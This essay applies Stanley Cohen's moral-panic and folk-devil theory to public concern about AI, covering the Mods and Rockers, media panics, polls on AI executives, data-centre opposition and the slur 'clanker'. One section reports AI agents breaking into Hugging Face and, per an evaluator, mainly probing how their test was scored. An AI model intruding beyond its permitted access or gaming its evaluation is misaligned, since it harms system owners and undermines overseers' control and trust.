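# Who plays the folk devil in concern about advanced AI

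## What is a folk devil, and what makes a target suitable?

A folk devil is a person or group that a frightened society sees as embodying a threat to its values. The term comes from Stanley Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a sociological study of how Britain reacted to two teenage groups of the 1960s, the smartly dressed Mods on scooters and the leather-clad Rockers on motorbikes. Cohen's later examples include supposed benefit cheats, unmarried mothers and social workers.

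Concern about advanced AI may have a folk devil too. The candidates include the technology, the companies that build it, the researchers, the people who warn of catastrophe, and ordinary people accused of passing off a machine's work as their own. Which of them qualifies depends on what the label requires.

Folk devils appear in moral panics, which Cohen defines as periods when a "condition, episode, person or group of persons" comes to be seen as a threat to a society's values and interests. The mass media present the threat in a stylised form. Editors, bishops and politicians take a moral stand against it, and experts offer diagnoses and remedies. The threat then fades, or gets worse and more visible. Because the threat can be a condition or an episode, a panic need not begin with a culprit. "Folk devil" is a narrower term. Cohen imagines a gallery of social types from which people learn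 which roles to copy and which to avoid. The folk devils in it are "visible reminders of what we should not be".

In *Moral panics as cultural politics* (2002), his introduction to the third edition of *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, Cohen explains that calling something a moral panic implies that people have exaggerated its extent or importance, either in itself or compared with more serious problems. It does not imply that the problem is imaginary.

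### The Mods and Rockers

The first incident took place at Clacton, a small resort on the east coast of England, over Easter 1964. Easter Sunday was the coldest for eighty years. Shopkeepers had few customers, and bored teenagers heard rumours that cafés and bars were refusing to serve some of them. A few groups scuffled and threw stones. Some teenagers rode up and down on bikes and scooters, while others broke windows and wrecked beach huts, and one boy fired a starting pistol into the air. Police arrested 97 people. Seven weeks later, over the Whitsun holiday, similar trouble at Bournemouth, Brighton and Margate led to another 196 arrests. Local authorities estimated the damage across all four resorts at a little under £1,300, including £513 at Clacton.

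On the Monday after the first disturbances, every national newspaper except *The Times* ran a leading report on them. The *Daily Telegraph*'s headline was "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups". Cohen finds three faults in this first round of coverage, which he calls the "inventory", a term from research on natural disasters for the stage at which people take stock of what has hit them.

Reporters exaggerated, writing of sieges and orgies of destruction, turning one overturned boat into "boats", and putting headlines about violence over stories in which none occurred. They also predicted more trouble, asking teenagers about their plans for the next bank holiday and filing stories even when nothing happened. Finally, words changed meaning, so that "Mod", which had named a taste in clothes, came to mean a delinquent. CYP Now's *Classic text revisited* recalls Cohen's example of a bus stop, where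 most people would be seen as waiting for a bus but Mods were seen as looking for trouble.

Cohen checked press accounts against court reports, interviews and his own observation. Newspapers had described gangs of well-off youths from London, drawn from every class, who invaded the coast on motorbikes and scooters to cause trouble. Most of the young people came by train or coach, or hitched. They formed loose crowds with no gang structure, and many were neither Mods nor Rockers. Offenders in a research sample at Margate took home an average of £11 a week. The Clacton offenders had an average of 15 shillings on them for the whole weekend.

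One story shows how the public image of these young people persisted after it was corrected. A boy told the Margate magistrates that he would pay his £75 fine by cheque, and the papers repeated this as proof that fines had no effect on such people. Three days later he admitted that he had no bank account and had never signed a cheque. Someone still quoted the story to Cohen at a magistrates' conference in 1968.

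The offenders were not blameless. Of the 24 people charged at Clacton, 23 had previous convictions, and Cohen reports real intimidation at Hastings that August. He also concedes that nobody could have watched every incident. But the charges were mostly for obstructing the police or threatening behaviour, and one offender had obtained an ice cream by fraud. Only about a tenth of the Clacton offenders faced charges involving violence.

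Magistrates, newspapers and MPs condemned the offenders. A Margate magistrate, Dr Simpson, called them "Sawdust Caesars", and more than 70 per cent of the public statements that Cohen collected from just after the Margate trouble used the phrase or a variation on it. David James, a Brighton MP, compared the mood in the town to that of a city after an earthquake. Another MP, Harold Gurden, had already moved a resolution for tougher measures against hooliganism, and he cited the Whitsun trouble as proof that his warning had been right. Sociologists call someone like Gurden a moral entrepreneur, meaning a person who campaigns to have something treated as a moral threat.

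Cohen calls the people with powers to act on the threat the "control culture". Their response went beyond the arrests and fines. Parliament took up a Malicious Damage Bill, which MPs openly tied to the seaside disturbances. Two years later, Clacton had a police patrol for Mods and Rockers with its own walkie-talkies. The *Daily Mirror* reported that at Whitsun 1966 the officers used the walkie-talkies only to help two lost little boys.

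### When condemnation makes things worse

Cohen attributes the continuing trouble partly to deviancy amplification, the process by which condemnation and control push a group further into the behaviour condemned. He took the model from the criminologist Leslie Wilkins. It begins when people punish some departure from the normal, which may be as slight as a way of dressing. The punishment cuts the offenders off from conventional society, so they come to see themselves as more deviant and seek out others in the same position. They then offend more, which brings more punishment. Cohen adds that this cycle is more likely when the group is vulnerable and its actions are highly visible, because such a group has more trouble resisting an identity that powerful people press on it.

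Clacton offers some support. The main rivalry there in 1964 was between Londoners and youths from the surrounding counties. The split into Mods and Rockers hardened later, partly because of the publicity. Families also began to travel down to watch, some with children on their shoulders.

The causal claim is nevertheless the shakiest part of the theory. By 2002 Cohen himself thought the link between moral panics and folk devils was the weakest in his book, and he called the idea that the media induce amplification "thin". Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, argues that the outcome depends on circumstances, since a panic can amplify the behaviour, stop it or turn it into something else. Some condemned groups, including gay men and welfare claimants, have responded by organising.

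### Five criteria, and hostility in particular

The sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned this kind of narrative into a checklist in their book *Moral Panics* (1994). They require concern, meaning that some reported conduct or event makes people anxious, and hostility towards those responsible. They also require consensus, meaning that a substantial part of society accepts that the threat is real and that these people cause it. Finally, the reaction must be disproportionate to the harm and volatile, meaning that it flares up suddenly and can die down as fast.

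Hostility is the criterion that produces a folk devil. To meet it, people must do more than worry about a danger. They must identify a set of wrongdoers, regard them as an enemy of respectable society, and draw a line between "them" and "us". Cohen makes a similar distinction about the British alarms over "mad cow" disease and foot-and-mouth disease. They were panics, but he doesn't count them as moral panics because people treated them mainly as technical matters of risk. He would call such an alarm a moral panic only if the argument became mainly about somebody's irresponsibility in taking the risk.

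Cohen's restatement of the criterion also allows hostility to spread from the people who embody the problem to the officials or professionals whom the public holds "ultimately" responsible, who may then become folk devils too. In 1987, doctors in Cleveland, in north-east England, diagnosed some 120 children as victims of sexual abuse within their families. Social workers removed children on the basis of a disputed diagnosis, and parents, police, doctors, lawyers and politicians all blamed one another. Cohen calls this a moral panic, though he says there was not even minimal agreement on what the episode was about. Different groups can therefore see different people as the villains in the same panic.

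Hostility and disproportion are separate criteria, so one can ask whom people blame for a danger, and in what terms, without first settling how great the danger is.

Garland thinks the five criteria leave out two essential parts of Cohen's idea. The first is a society's moral soul-searching, and the second is that people see the offending conduct as a symptom. His example is a run of teenage shootings in London in early 2007. Tony Blair, then prime minister, insisted that the deaths were not a metaphor for the state of British society. Alan Duncan, for the opposition, saw in them a "collapse of authority", and at the same time complained of obesity, children's allergies, binge drinking and a shortage of organ donors.

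### Why the target is usually weak

Garland lists conditions that make a moral panic easier to start, including a sensationalist press, the discovery of a new form of deviance, an audience already primed to worry, and marginal outsiders who are suitable as folk devils. Such outsiders have few allies in the press and little chance of giving the public their own account.

Garland draws on Freud to explain why one marginal group attracts the blame and another escapes it. In his account, the chosen group has features that make it easy for a society to project its own guilt and ambivalence onto it. He suggests, for instance, that the loathing for paedophiles is so intense partly because parents feel guilty about neglecting their children and because there is a wider unease about the sexualisation of culture.

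Projection is hard to test. Garland himself reports the criminologist Paul Rock's objection that writers on moral panics often fail to show that the background anxieties exist, let alone that they caused the outcry. Projection is better treated as a hypothesis about a folk devil already identified than as a way to identify one.

The plainest statement that a target's weakness matters is in Cohen's 2002 introduction, where he asks why the scandal over Stephen Lawrence's murder never became a full moral panic. In April 1993 a group of white youths stabbed Lawrence, a Black 18-year-old, to death at a bus stop in south London. The police failed to bring the known suspects to trial, and in 1999 a judicial inquiry under Sir William Macpherson found institutional racism in the force. Public attention shifted from the victim to the police, but Cohen judged them "just unsuitable as folk devils". They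 had the power to deny or play down the charges, and right-wing newspapers supported them.

Cohen concludes that the case lacked a suitable enemy, a suitable victim, and agreement that the wrong was present throughout society. He describes a suitable enemy as "a soft target, easily denounced, with little power" and preferably no access to public debate. The victim was unsuitable because much of the public did not identify with young Black men in the inner city.

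Three ingredients of a panic were missing at once in the Lawrence case, so it cannot show that the power of the police would have been enough to prevent one by itself. Social workers in the 1980s had legal authority to take children from their parents, yet they still became folk devils. Cohen points to the vulnerability of a demoralised and mostly female profession. Suitability seems to depend on weakness in the public argument, and someone can be weak there while holding considerable power elsewhere. Sociologists disagree about whether the really powerful can ever fill the role.

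### Five tests for a folk devil

These sources suggest five tests. The checklist is this reference's own and does not appear in this form in Cohen, Garland, or Goode and Ben-Yehuda.

1. The target is recognisable. Cohen's folk devils are social types that people can picture, which a kind of event or a banned activity is not.
2. People condemn it morally. They accuse it of wickedness or culpable irresponsibility, as the hostility criterion requires, and do more than fear what it might do.
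3. They stereotype it. One stock description covers every member of the group, whatever the individuals are like.
4. They make it stand for a wider trouble. This is Garland's symptom, and Cohen's name for the same habit of mind is "It's Not Only This".
5. It is too weak to contest the label. This comes from Cohen's suitable enemy and Garland's marginal outsiders.

The other tests concern how people portray a target, while weakness concerns the target's own position. Theorists added it to explain why some panics succeed. A target that meets every test except weakness is therefore a disputed case and shouldn't be dismissed at once.

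The Mods and Rockers meet all five. A scooter or a fur-collared anorak was enough to identify a Mod and provoke hostility. At the first Clacton trial the prosecutor, Thomas Holdcroft, condemned the defendants' characters as well as their acts, calling them arrogant, immature and without regard for the law or other people's safety. The stereotype was so loose that commentators called Mods dirty and scruffy but also slickly dressed. People talked about the disturbances as part of a wider trouble that included pregnant schoolgirls, drug-taking, long hair and marches against nuclear weapons. Yet many of the same public figures insisted that the offenders were a tiny minority of an excellent generation. Cohen sees no real conflict between these claims, since a folk devil has to look abnormal against a background of decent, normal people.

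The Mods and Rockers were also weak targets. In the Margate sample, the typical Rocker was an unskilled manual worker, the typical Mod was a semi-skilled one, and nearly all had left school at 15. Newspapers printed interviews with them, but Cohen suspects that reporters shaped many of these to fit their idea of how a hooligan ought to talk. The Vespa and Lambretta scooter clubs had a public voice but used it to distance themselves from the disturbances.

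### Which fear of AI?

"Concern about AI" covers several worries, with different possible villains. People who fear that advanced systems could cause mass death or escape human control may blame the systems themselves, or the companies and researchers who build them. Those who think this fear is absurd may blame the people who spread it. People worried about jobs may blame employers who replace their staff with AI and the firms that sell it to them. Data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs, raise objections about electricity, water, noise and land, and objectors may blame a developer, a power company or the local council that gave permission.

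In disputes over cheating and faked authorship, the accused may be a single student, writer or illustrator with no organisation to speak for them. Of all the possible targets, these people look most like the ones Cohen described, though the alarm about them has little to do with human extinction. Hostility in one of these disputes is not by itself evidence of hostility in another. A resident who is furious with a data centre's developer, for example, may have no view on whether AI will escape human control.

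## Can the technology itself be the folk devil?

When people fear that AI will escape human control, the obvious villain is the AI itself. But a computer program is an unusual enemy of respectable society, and sociologists disagree about whether alarms about objects have a folk devil at all.

### Panics about things

Goode and Ben-Yehuda insist that every moral panic has an identifiable folk devil. The sociologist Chas Critcher disagrees in his chapter of Nicholas and O'Malley's *Moral Panics, Social Fears, and the Media*. He studied British alarms over the drug ecstasy and over "video nasties", violent horror films available on cassette in the 1980s. He found that the threat in both cases came from the object rather than from human agents, and concluded that a moral panic can happen without a folk devil. Greco and Brown (2025), in *The Last Moral Panic*, also allow for this, since they define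 a moral panic by an irrational belief that exaggerates the threat from a "social problem", which need not be a person.

The Danish media scholar Kirsten Drotner calls alarms about new media "media panics". In her model, existing media start and spread the discussion. The discussion is emotional, and people judge the new medium either good or bad, with the bad side usually more prominent. Adults do the talking, mostly about children and young people, and those who lead the discussion often have a professional stake in it, as librarians, critics or academics. A single case often sets off the panic. The panic peaks when a public or professional body intervenes, then fades as the problem appears to be solved.

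Critcher points out that folk devils are absent from Drotner's list. The new medium takes their place. Walsh (2020), in *Social media and moral panics*, treats social media as the latest such object, after penny dreadfuls, pinball machines, comic books and video nasties. Drotner remarks that each new panic develops "as if it was the first time". One of her explanations, a psychoanalytic one, is that adults who claim to be protecting children are really mourning the loss of their own childhood. This is close to Garland's idea of projection and just as hard to test.

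Critcher's *Screen Savers* compares reactions to film and video games. Official opinion about film reversed. In 1916 the British Home Secretary, Herbert Samuel, reported that chief constables almost unanimously blamed films for much of the recent rise in juvenile delinquency. In 1932, as Home Secretary again, he told the House of Commons that there would probably be more crime if the cinema had never existed.

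Alarm about video games was strongest in the United States. In a popular 1999 polemic, Grossman and DeGaetano called screen violence "toxic" and attacked particular games, including Doom, which had become associated with the massacre at Columbine High School. In a 2004 academic journal article, the psychologist Craig Anderson compared the industry's response to tobacco companies finding "experts" to dispute the link between smoking and lung cancer.

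In Critcher's account, the critics describe a game much as they would a poison. They see the children who play it as victims, though ones who may go on to hurt somebody. They reserve the charge of bad conduct for the manufacturers, whom they accuse of caring only about money.

Critcher adds that the games' popularity made it harder to demonise the games or the players, because many people could testify that violent fantasies on screen did not carry over into real life. He thinks the American reaction went through nearly all the stages of a moral panic but did not produce effective controls, because the constitution protects free expression. Britain gave games certificates under its existing system for films and videos.

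Hostility to a technology can also extend to the people who use it. *Socio-technical context for insertable devices* describes this with microchips and other devices that people put under their skin. Repugnance towards the technology came with moral condemnation of its use. Skip Daly, a Nevada politician, proposed a ban that would have covered people who wanted the implant.

Worries about what chatbots do to schoolchildren fit Drotner's model fairly well. Fear of an AI catastrophe fits it less well, partly because children are no longer at the centre. Also, any harm from a video game comes through the person who plays it, whereas the feared AI makes its own plans and carries them out. This makes it at least somewhat like a character, unlike a film projector or a games console.

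### A scapegoat with no fixed identity

In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), Sasha Luccioni and Travis LaCroix argue that the AI cast as folk devil is a fiction. They think alarm about AI superficially resembles the panics Cohen described, but that it targets a "fictional, hyper-capable, anthropomorphic projection of commercial software products" rather than a marginal group of people. They call AI a scapegoat for troubles that have other causes.

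Luccioni and LaCroix begin their argument with the name "artificial intelligence", which they describe as largely 1950s branding that John McCarthy and his colleagues needed to interest funders in a summer workshop at Dartmouth College and to set their work apart from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. People now use the name for computing methods, individual models, finished applications, research programmes, the underlying infrastructure, and future systems that nobody has built. Someone may begin a sentence about one of these and finish it about another without noticing. Luccioni and LaCroix call this "referential indeterminacy".

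They also claim that people have never agreed on what a system must do to count as AI ("conceptual indeterminacy"), and they doubt that the systems share any underlying nature ("ontological indeterminacy"). None of these claims entails the others. For instance, "things bought on a Tuesday" has a clear definition, but the things have no common nature.

Luccioni and LaCroix class "AI" as a "thick" concept, a philosophers' term for one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. Calling a program AI can credit it with intelligence, autonomy or authority. The phrase "autonomous agent" goes further by presenting software, human labour, security arrangements and hardware as a single thing that acts by itself. Once people picture such a thing, they can blame it, and they overlook the decisions of those who built it and put it to use.

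Luccioni and LaCroix also argue that protesters who attack AI as one powerful and independent being confirm the picture that companies use to sell their products. They call this "reification", or treating an abstraction as if it were a thing. *From moral panic to pragmatic governance* (2026), an article about AI in employment, education and ethics, makes the milder claim that picturing AI as an existential agent draws attention to speculative futures, while picturing it as infrastructure draws attention to how risks and responsibilities arise now.

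Luccioni and LaCroix's evidence includes photographs from Montréal of the words "AI DIE" on an advertising column and "FUCK AI" on a traffic sign. Vandals who attacked Mila, an AI research institute in the city, left the words "BURN THE DATA CENTERS". Luccioni and LaCroix also report that protest posters have shown killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use.

The slogans show people attacking very different things under one name, but they are weaker evidence that anyone has overlooked the companies. One of the Montréal slogans reads, in French, "artificial intelligence, very real surveillance", and surveillance implies that somebody is watching. "AI" on a placard may also be shorthand for an industry, as "Wall Street" is for bankers. Luccioni and LaCroix's paper is theoretical, and they do not measure whether people who attack "AI" blame companies less than people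 who use more precise terms do.

Something with a vague name can still be a folk devil. Newspapers could apply "Mod" to almost any teenager at the seaside. Vague names make stereotyping easier, and if Luccioni and LaCroix are right that "AI" has no single referent, it is even vaguer than "Mod" was.

### Whom 173 YouTube comments blamed

One small study bears directly on whom people hold responsible. *The Digital Construction of Artificial Intelligence as a Crime Threat* (2026) examines 173 of the 229 comments under a YouTube video called "Can Artificial Intelligence Commit Crimes?". The researchers excluded the other 56, which contained only emojis, feedback about the channel or requests for other videos.

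They coded these comments under five headings, which they present as the stages of a moral panic: perceiving a threat, naming a folk devil, expressing concern, proposing a solution, and subsidence, which covers comments that play the matter down. Subsidence had the most comments, with 50, and the folk devil heading had 45. The researchers report that 30 comments, or 29 per cent, treated AI as a threat, but 30 is 17 per cent of the 173 comments. The 29 per cent may be the figure for subsidence, since 50 is 29 per cent of 173.

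When commenters held somebody responsible for crimes by AI, they most often named programmers, designers, developers, users or technology companies (33 comments), though anyone who saw only the 45 might conclude that AI was the folk devil. The most popular remedy was to restrict AI (16 comments). Many commenters weren't alarmed. Fifty played the threat down, 28 of them with a joke and only three with an argument.

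The study covers a single video, whose title had already raised the question of guilt. People who comment on YouTube are not a representative sample of a video's audience, let alone the public. The count of 33 also combines users of AI with the companies that sell it, although a panic about users would be very different from a panic about companies. At most, the study shows that people can find AI threatening and still look for a human to blame.

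### Clankers and useless bots

People also insult the machines directly. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) lists 15 text patterns for finding insults in conversations with chatbots, including words such as "stupid", "useless", "garbage" and "brainless", and phrases such as "waste of time" and "worst bot". Most of these are complaints that the chatbot doesn't work, and people say similar things to other machines, such as printers. The list shows which insults the researchers thought worth looking for, but not how often users type them or what else users say.

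In 2025, people took up "clanker", a rude name for droids in *Star Wars*, as an insult for robots and AI programs. That July, US Senator Ruben Gallego promoted his bill by writing that nobody would have to "talk to a clanker" if they didn't want to. In August, the radio station Michigan Public ran a headline about the search for an insult for robots, *It's 2025, the year we decided we need a widespread slur* (2025).

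Adam Aleksic, who makes videos about language, thinks "clanker" spread by analogy with the most notorious racist slur in American English, according to *Word of the week* in the language newsletter fritinancy. Members of a *Star Wars* forum argue over whether to pronounce the final "r", as people do about that word. Aleksic also finds something paradoxical in using "clanker" as a slur. One difficulty is that a slur demeans people who are entitled to respect, and few people think a customer-service bot is entitled to any.

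The programmer Armin Ronacher used the word for the opposite purpose. In *Clanker* (2026) he explains that he had been writing it in place of "agent", the industry's term for an AI program that carries out tasks by itself. He wanted to distance himself from the machine, which he says is not a person, a co-worker or a friend. Several readers objected that the word sounded like a slur, and one thought it sounded close to the racist word.

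People who use "clanker" as Ronacher does refuse to give the machine a character, while those who play on the racist parallel cast it as a despised minority, at least as a joke. The second use comes closer to making the machine a folk devil, but such jokes are poor evidence that anybody hates robots.

### Must the accused be capable of guilt?

A philosopher might object that this search is confused. To condemn someone morally is to say that they did wrong and should have known better, and on a common view, a program isn't capable of knowing better. People dread floods and swear at cars that won't start, but they don't regard either as wicked. If an AI is like these, it can be dangerous and infuriating without being a folk devil.

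However, Goode and Ben-Yehuda's hostility criterion concerns how people regard the target, not what it deserves. Many of the teenagers at the seaside in 1964 were folk devils even though they had done nothing like what the newspapers described. A society could in principle make a folk devil of something incapable of wrongdoing, just by treating it as guilty.

The objection then becomes a factual one, that people do not in practice treat AI as guilty. Some evidence supports this. The YouTube commenters mostly named humans, and the insults in the search patterns are mostly about incompetence. Cohen's condition for calling the "mad cow" alarm a moral panic also supports it, because he had in mind the irresponsibility of people or institutions, not of the cows. The comparison with AI fails where the machine seems to act on its own initiative, because people can then cast the machine as the wrongdoer.

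### Who was to blame for the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. A person who did the same might well have been prosecuted.

Some news organisations cast the agents as villains, sometimes using verbs that would suit a fugitive or a spy. Mashable's headline was "OpenAI agent went rogue, escaped, and hacked Hugging Face". Reuters, reporting in September on an earlier approach to the same platform, wrote of "OpenAI's rogue agents". The BBC also used "rogue" about another incident, in which an OpenAI agent had "infiltrated" an Australian government website.

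Luccioni and LaCroix blame OpenAI. They think talk of rogue and autonomous agents made the company's security failures look like unpredictable quirks of behaviour. They would rather people examined the incident under ordinary principles of corporate responsibility, cybersecurity and product safety. They cite OpenAI's own statement on this point, among other sources. They also cite the Reuters, Mashable and BBC reports as examples of how the language of agency draws attention away from the companies.

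The headlines are weak evidence for that, because all three name OpenAI. Reuters uses the possessive, so a reader would know at once whose agents they were. "Rogue" suggests that the agents disobeyed, which may soften the charge against the company but doesn't remove it. When newspapers call a bank employee who hid enormous losses a "rogue trader", people still ask who was supervising him.

At least one politician in Washington, Senator Josh Hawley, opened an investigation of OpenAI, according to Axios in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined the agents themselves and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test they were taking was scored. This conclusion attributes a motive to the agents, but one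 can accept it without thinking them wicked.

A few headlines and one senator are not enough to show where most of the public put the blame, but they do show that the accounts were compatible. A person can believe both that the agents went rogue and that OpenAI should have stopped them. Believing the agents were dangerous even strengthens the case against the company running them.

The incident also fits poorly with Luccioni and LaCroix's description of the panic's target as fictional. They are thinking mainly of a future system with vast powers, but these agents existed and did break in. If any part is fictional, it is the character people give the software when they tell the story.

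### The five tests

The technology has a recognisable image, since most people know what a killer robot looks like. Michigan Public illustrated its piece about insults with a photograph of two androids, although the AI people usually use is a text box on a screen.

Of the tests for a folk devil, the technology passes stereotyping most easily. Luccioni and LaCroix complain that one description now covers systems with little in common, so that a claim about a chatbot becomes a claim about a superintelligence.

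AI also stands for wider problems. The Montréal slogans connect it with surveillance, the "smart city" and what one calls "tech hell". Luccioni and LaCroix trace the anxiety to exploitation and concentrated economic power, and treat AI as the visible symptom. Their reading is open to Paul Rock's objection about unproven background anxieties, but the slogans alone show that some people use AI as a symbol for more than software.

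It is doubtful that people morally condemn the technology itself. They call AI dangerous, useless and rogue, and some enjoy calling it a clanker, but very few of the accusations in this material are that a machine has behaved wickedly and should be ashamed. When people assign responsibility, they tend to blame a programmer, a user or a company. Critics of video games likewise thought the product harmful and the manufacturers unscrupulous.

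An AI system only partly meets the test of weakness. It cannot hire a lawyer or demand a correction from a newspaper, and it has no reputation of its own to defend. But while the teenagers at Clacton had nobody to speak for them, a commercial AI system has an owner who can contest the label, with lawyers, a press office and a good deal of money. If Luccioni and LaCroix are right, the owner may sometimes prefer not to, because it is more convenient for the company if people blame a rogue machine instead of the company's carelessness.

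## Are the AI companies and their leaders the folk devil?

AI companies and their leaders seem like better candidates for the folk devil than the software, because they can be guilty of wrongdoing and large majorities of young Americans say they don't trust them. But moral panic theory requires far more than distrust, and much of the evidence that people hate AI companies shows only distrust.

Distrust is a judgement about what somebody is likely to do. A homeowner who checks every line of a builder's invoice distrusts him but may still like him. An accusation of wrongdoing is a claim that a particular company did something, which a court or a journalist can in principle prove or refute. Hostility, in Goode and Ben-Yehuda's sense, is a judgement about what sort of people the accused are.

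AI companies face many accusations. Futurism's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology* lists air pollution from a Memphis data centre owned by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the use of copyrighted works to train models, worsening scams, and mental breakdowns among some heavy users of chatbots. Superhuman Mail, an email company, faces a class action over an editing feature that allegedly used the likenesses of journalists and scientists without their consent. Another accusation concerns OpenAI's failure to contain the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Any of these could make people hostile, but someone can also make such an accusation while seeing the company as an ordinary business that broke the rules.

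### What the polls measure

In August 2026, CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab published the poll most often cited as evidence of hatred toward AI executives. They gave 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 the names of nine technology leaders. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports the question as "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" The figures below come from Wilkins and from *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names* (Financial Express).

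| Executive | Company | "Don't trust" |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Karp | Palantir | 81% |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir | 79% |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | about 76% |
| Sundar Pichai | Alphabet (Google) | about 74% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 71% |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX, xAI | 70% |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | about 70% |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 69% |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 65% |

The question measures only distrust, and only on one subject, so it doesn't support Wilkins's headline that young people hate these men. A respondent who thought Nadella was decent but under too much pressure from shareholders could reasonably have chosen "don't trust".

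Nadella's "trust" figure was 35 per cent, which with his 65 per cent distrust makes 100, so respondents apparently had no way to say that they didn't know, even about less famous executives. In June 2026 Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 American adults which AI tools they had heard of, and only 59 per cent of those under 30 picked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Yet Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did worse than Musk in the CNBC poll. If the two samples are comparable, at least 17 per cent of young adults distrusted the head of a company whose main product they had never heard of. They can't have been judging Amodei's record, so they were probably judging technology executives in general or guessing.

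Young Americans are also pessimistic about much else. Nearly 80 per cent of the CNBC sample took a negative view of the US economy. That same month, Talev (2026), in *Youth poll*, reported on a survey of young people for Axios under the headline "Thumbs down on everything". In that survey, 3 per cent said they had lost a job because of AI and 24 per cent knew somebody who had been affected. It would help to know how respondents would rate the heads of banks or oil companies on the CNBC question.

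For a larger survey, the Axios Harris Poll 100, The Harris Poll (2026) questioned 18,523 Americans between 13 February and 3 March 2026. Each rated two companies they were at least somewhat familiar with on six dimensions of reputation. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from a gap of one point in 2024. Reputation scores measure something closer to distrust than to hostility. The widening gap also suggests that opinion of the company increasingly follows party loyalty, which fits poorly with Goode and Ben-Yehuda's consensus criterion.

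Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (May 2026) came closer to asking about hostility. The pollsters listed xAI, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir, Anthropic and Google, and asked whether people had "strong feelings, positive or negative" about any of them. The poll reports that most respondents had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart. This is evidence against widespread hatred of particular firms, but people may still resent "Big Tech" as a whole without knowing which company makes Claude.

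Gallup surveyed 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 between 24 February and 4 March 2026, and 31 per cent said AI made them angry, nine points more than a year earlier. Anxiety was more common, at 42 per cent, but had barely changed. These respondents were describing their feelings about AI, not about the people who sell it. Zach Hrynowski, a Gallup researcher, suggests in The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of, and angry about, artificial intelligence* that students may feel they paid for a degree only to see AI upend the work it was meant to lead to. Pew Research's finding, reported by Euronews (2026), that 52 per cent of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021, is also about AI rather than the people who sell it.

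None of these questions covers whom people hold responsible when AI harms somebody. The closest evidence is about regulation. In the CNBC poll, 40 per cent wanted the federal government to set the rules for AI, 36 per cent preferred an independent expert body and 8 per cent wanted no regulation. Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* lists liability among the public's priorities, along with privacy and child safety. This suggests that people want somebody to answer for harm, but it doesn't show whether they mean the developer, the business that uses the system or the person who typed the request. Wanting rules for an industry isn't a sign of hostility either, since most people want rules for airlines.

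All of these samples are American, and their results don't generalise. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that trust in ChatGPT and Gemini, Google's chatbot, rose over the year in nearly every market it tracks. Distrust was almost entirely confined to developed English-speaking countries. In Africa, Asia and South America, the share of people who trusted AI exceeded the share who didn't by about 50 percentage points on average. AI executives are probably folk devils in only a handful of countries, if anywhere.

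### The trouble with data centres

People who can't tell Anthropic from xAI can still see a data centre near their homes. Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll in which more than 60 per cent of Americans opposed building AI facilities in their area. In the CNBC survey, 60 per cent of young adults wanted construction to slow down and 15 per cent wanted it to speed up. Both questions measure opposition to construction, and people who oppose it may or may not have a low opinion of the companies responsible.

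Some governments have responded by temporarily halting data-centre construction. Luccioni and LaCroix list San Francisco, Hamilton in Ontario, New York State and Thailand among them, and call the issue one of the most bipartisan in the November 2026 midterm elections. Voters in a town of 12,000 near St Louis removed every incumbent on the council after it approved a data-centre project, according to Fortune (2026).

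Residents' complaints are mostly practical. Data centres use enormous amounts of electricity and water, sometimes in regions that already have droughts or ageing power grids, as Fortune notes. Campaigners link them to higher household electricity bills and complain that they bring few lasting jobs. Luccioni and LaCroix write that a local grid can take years to add enough capacity for a new data centre, so some operators install their own fossil-fuel generators on the site. xAI did this on a large scale with gas turbines at its Colossus 1 data centre, and residents protested and took legal action over the pollution.

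A few opponents have attacked the sites themselves. Luccioni and LaCroix report that activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam. They rightly distinguish this property damage from "physical violence", a term the media sometimes use for such acts. People who wreck a building site clearly want to stop the building, but the act is little evidence of what they think of the owner.

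In August 2026 the American columnist Jonah Goldberg, in *Beware the moral panic over AI data centers*, wrote that "we seem to have a moral panic on our hands". He cites Cohen and compares the opposition to earlier alarms over comic books and Dungeons and Dragons. His evidence includes a poll in which more people would accept a nuclear power plant or a steel factory in their community than a data centre, a result he calls "bonkers". He also quotes some very strange claims from opponents. *War Room*, the programme of Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, describes data centres as "weapons labs" for use on Americans, and its technology correspondent likens them to the neurons of the Antichrist. A Kentucky farmer who refused $26 million for her property told CNN that data-centre vibrations can raise levels of cortisol, a stress hormone. Goldberg suspects that foreign governments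 may be stirring up the opposition, as he says they did over fracking, but he gives no evidence for this.

Goldberg concedes that data centres use a lot of water, though less than some people claim, that they can push up electricity rates, and that they are ugly. This is consistent with his charge, since the alarm over child abduction that he recalls from his youth also began with real abductions.

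He needs to show that the reaction is excessive, and his examples don't establish it. Bannon's correspondent and one farmer show that some opponents believe odd things, but not that councils and states halted construction for such reasons. The poll result isn't obviously irrational either. A steel factory or a nuclear plant pollutes or frightens the neighbours, but it also employs people for decades, and the lack of permanent jobs is one of the main complaints about data centres.

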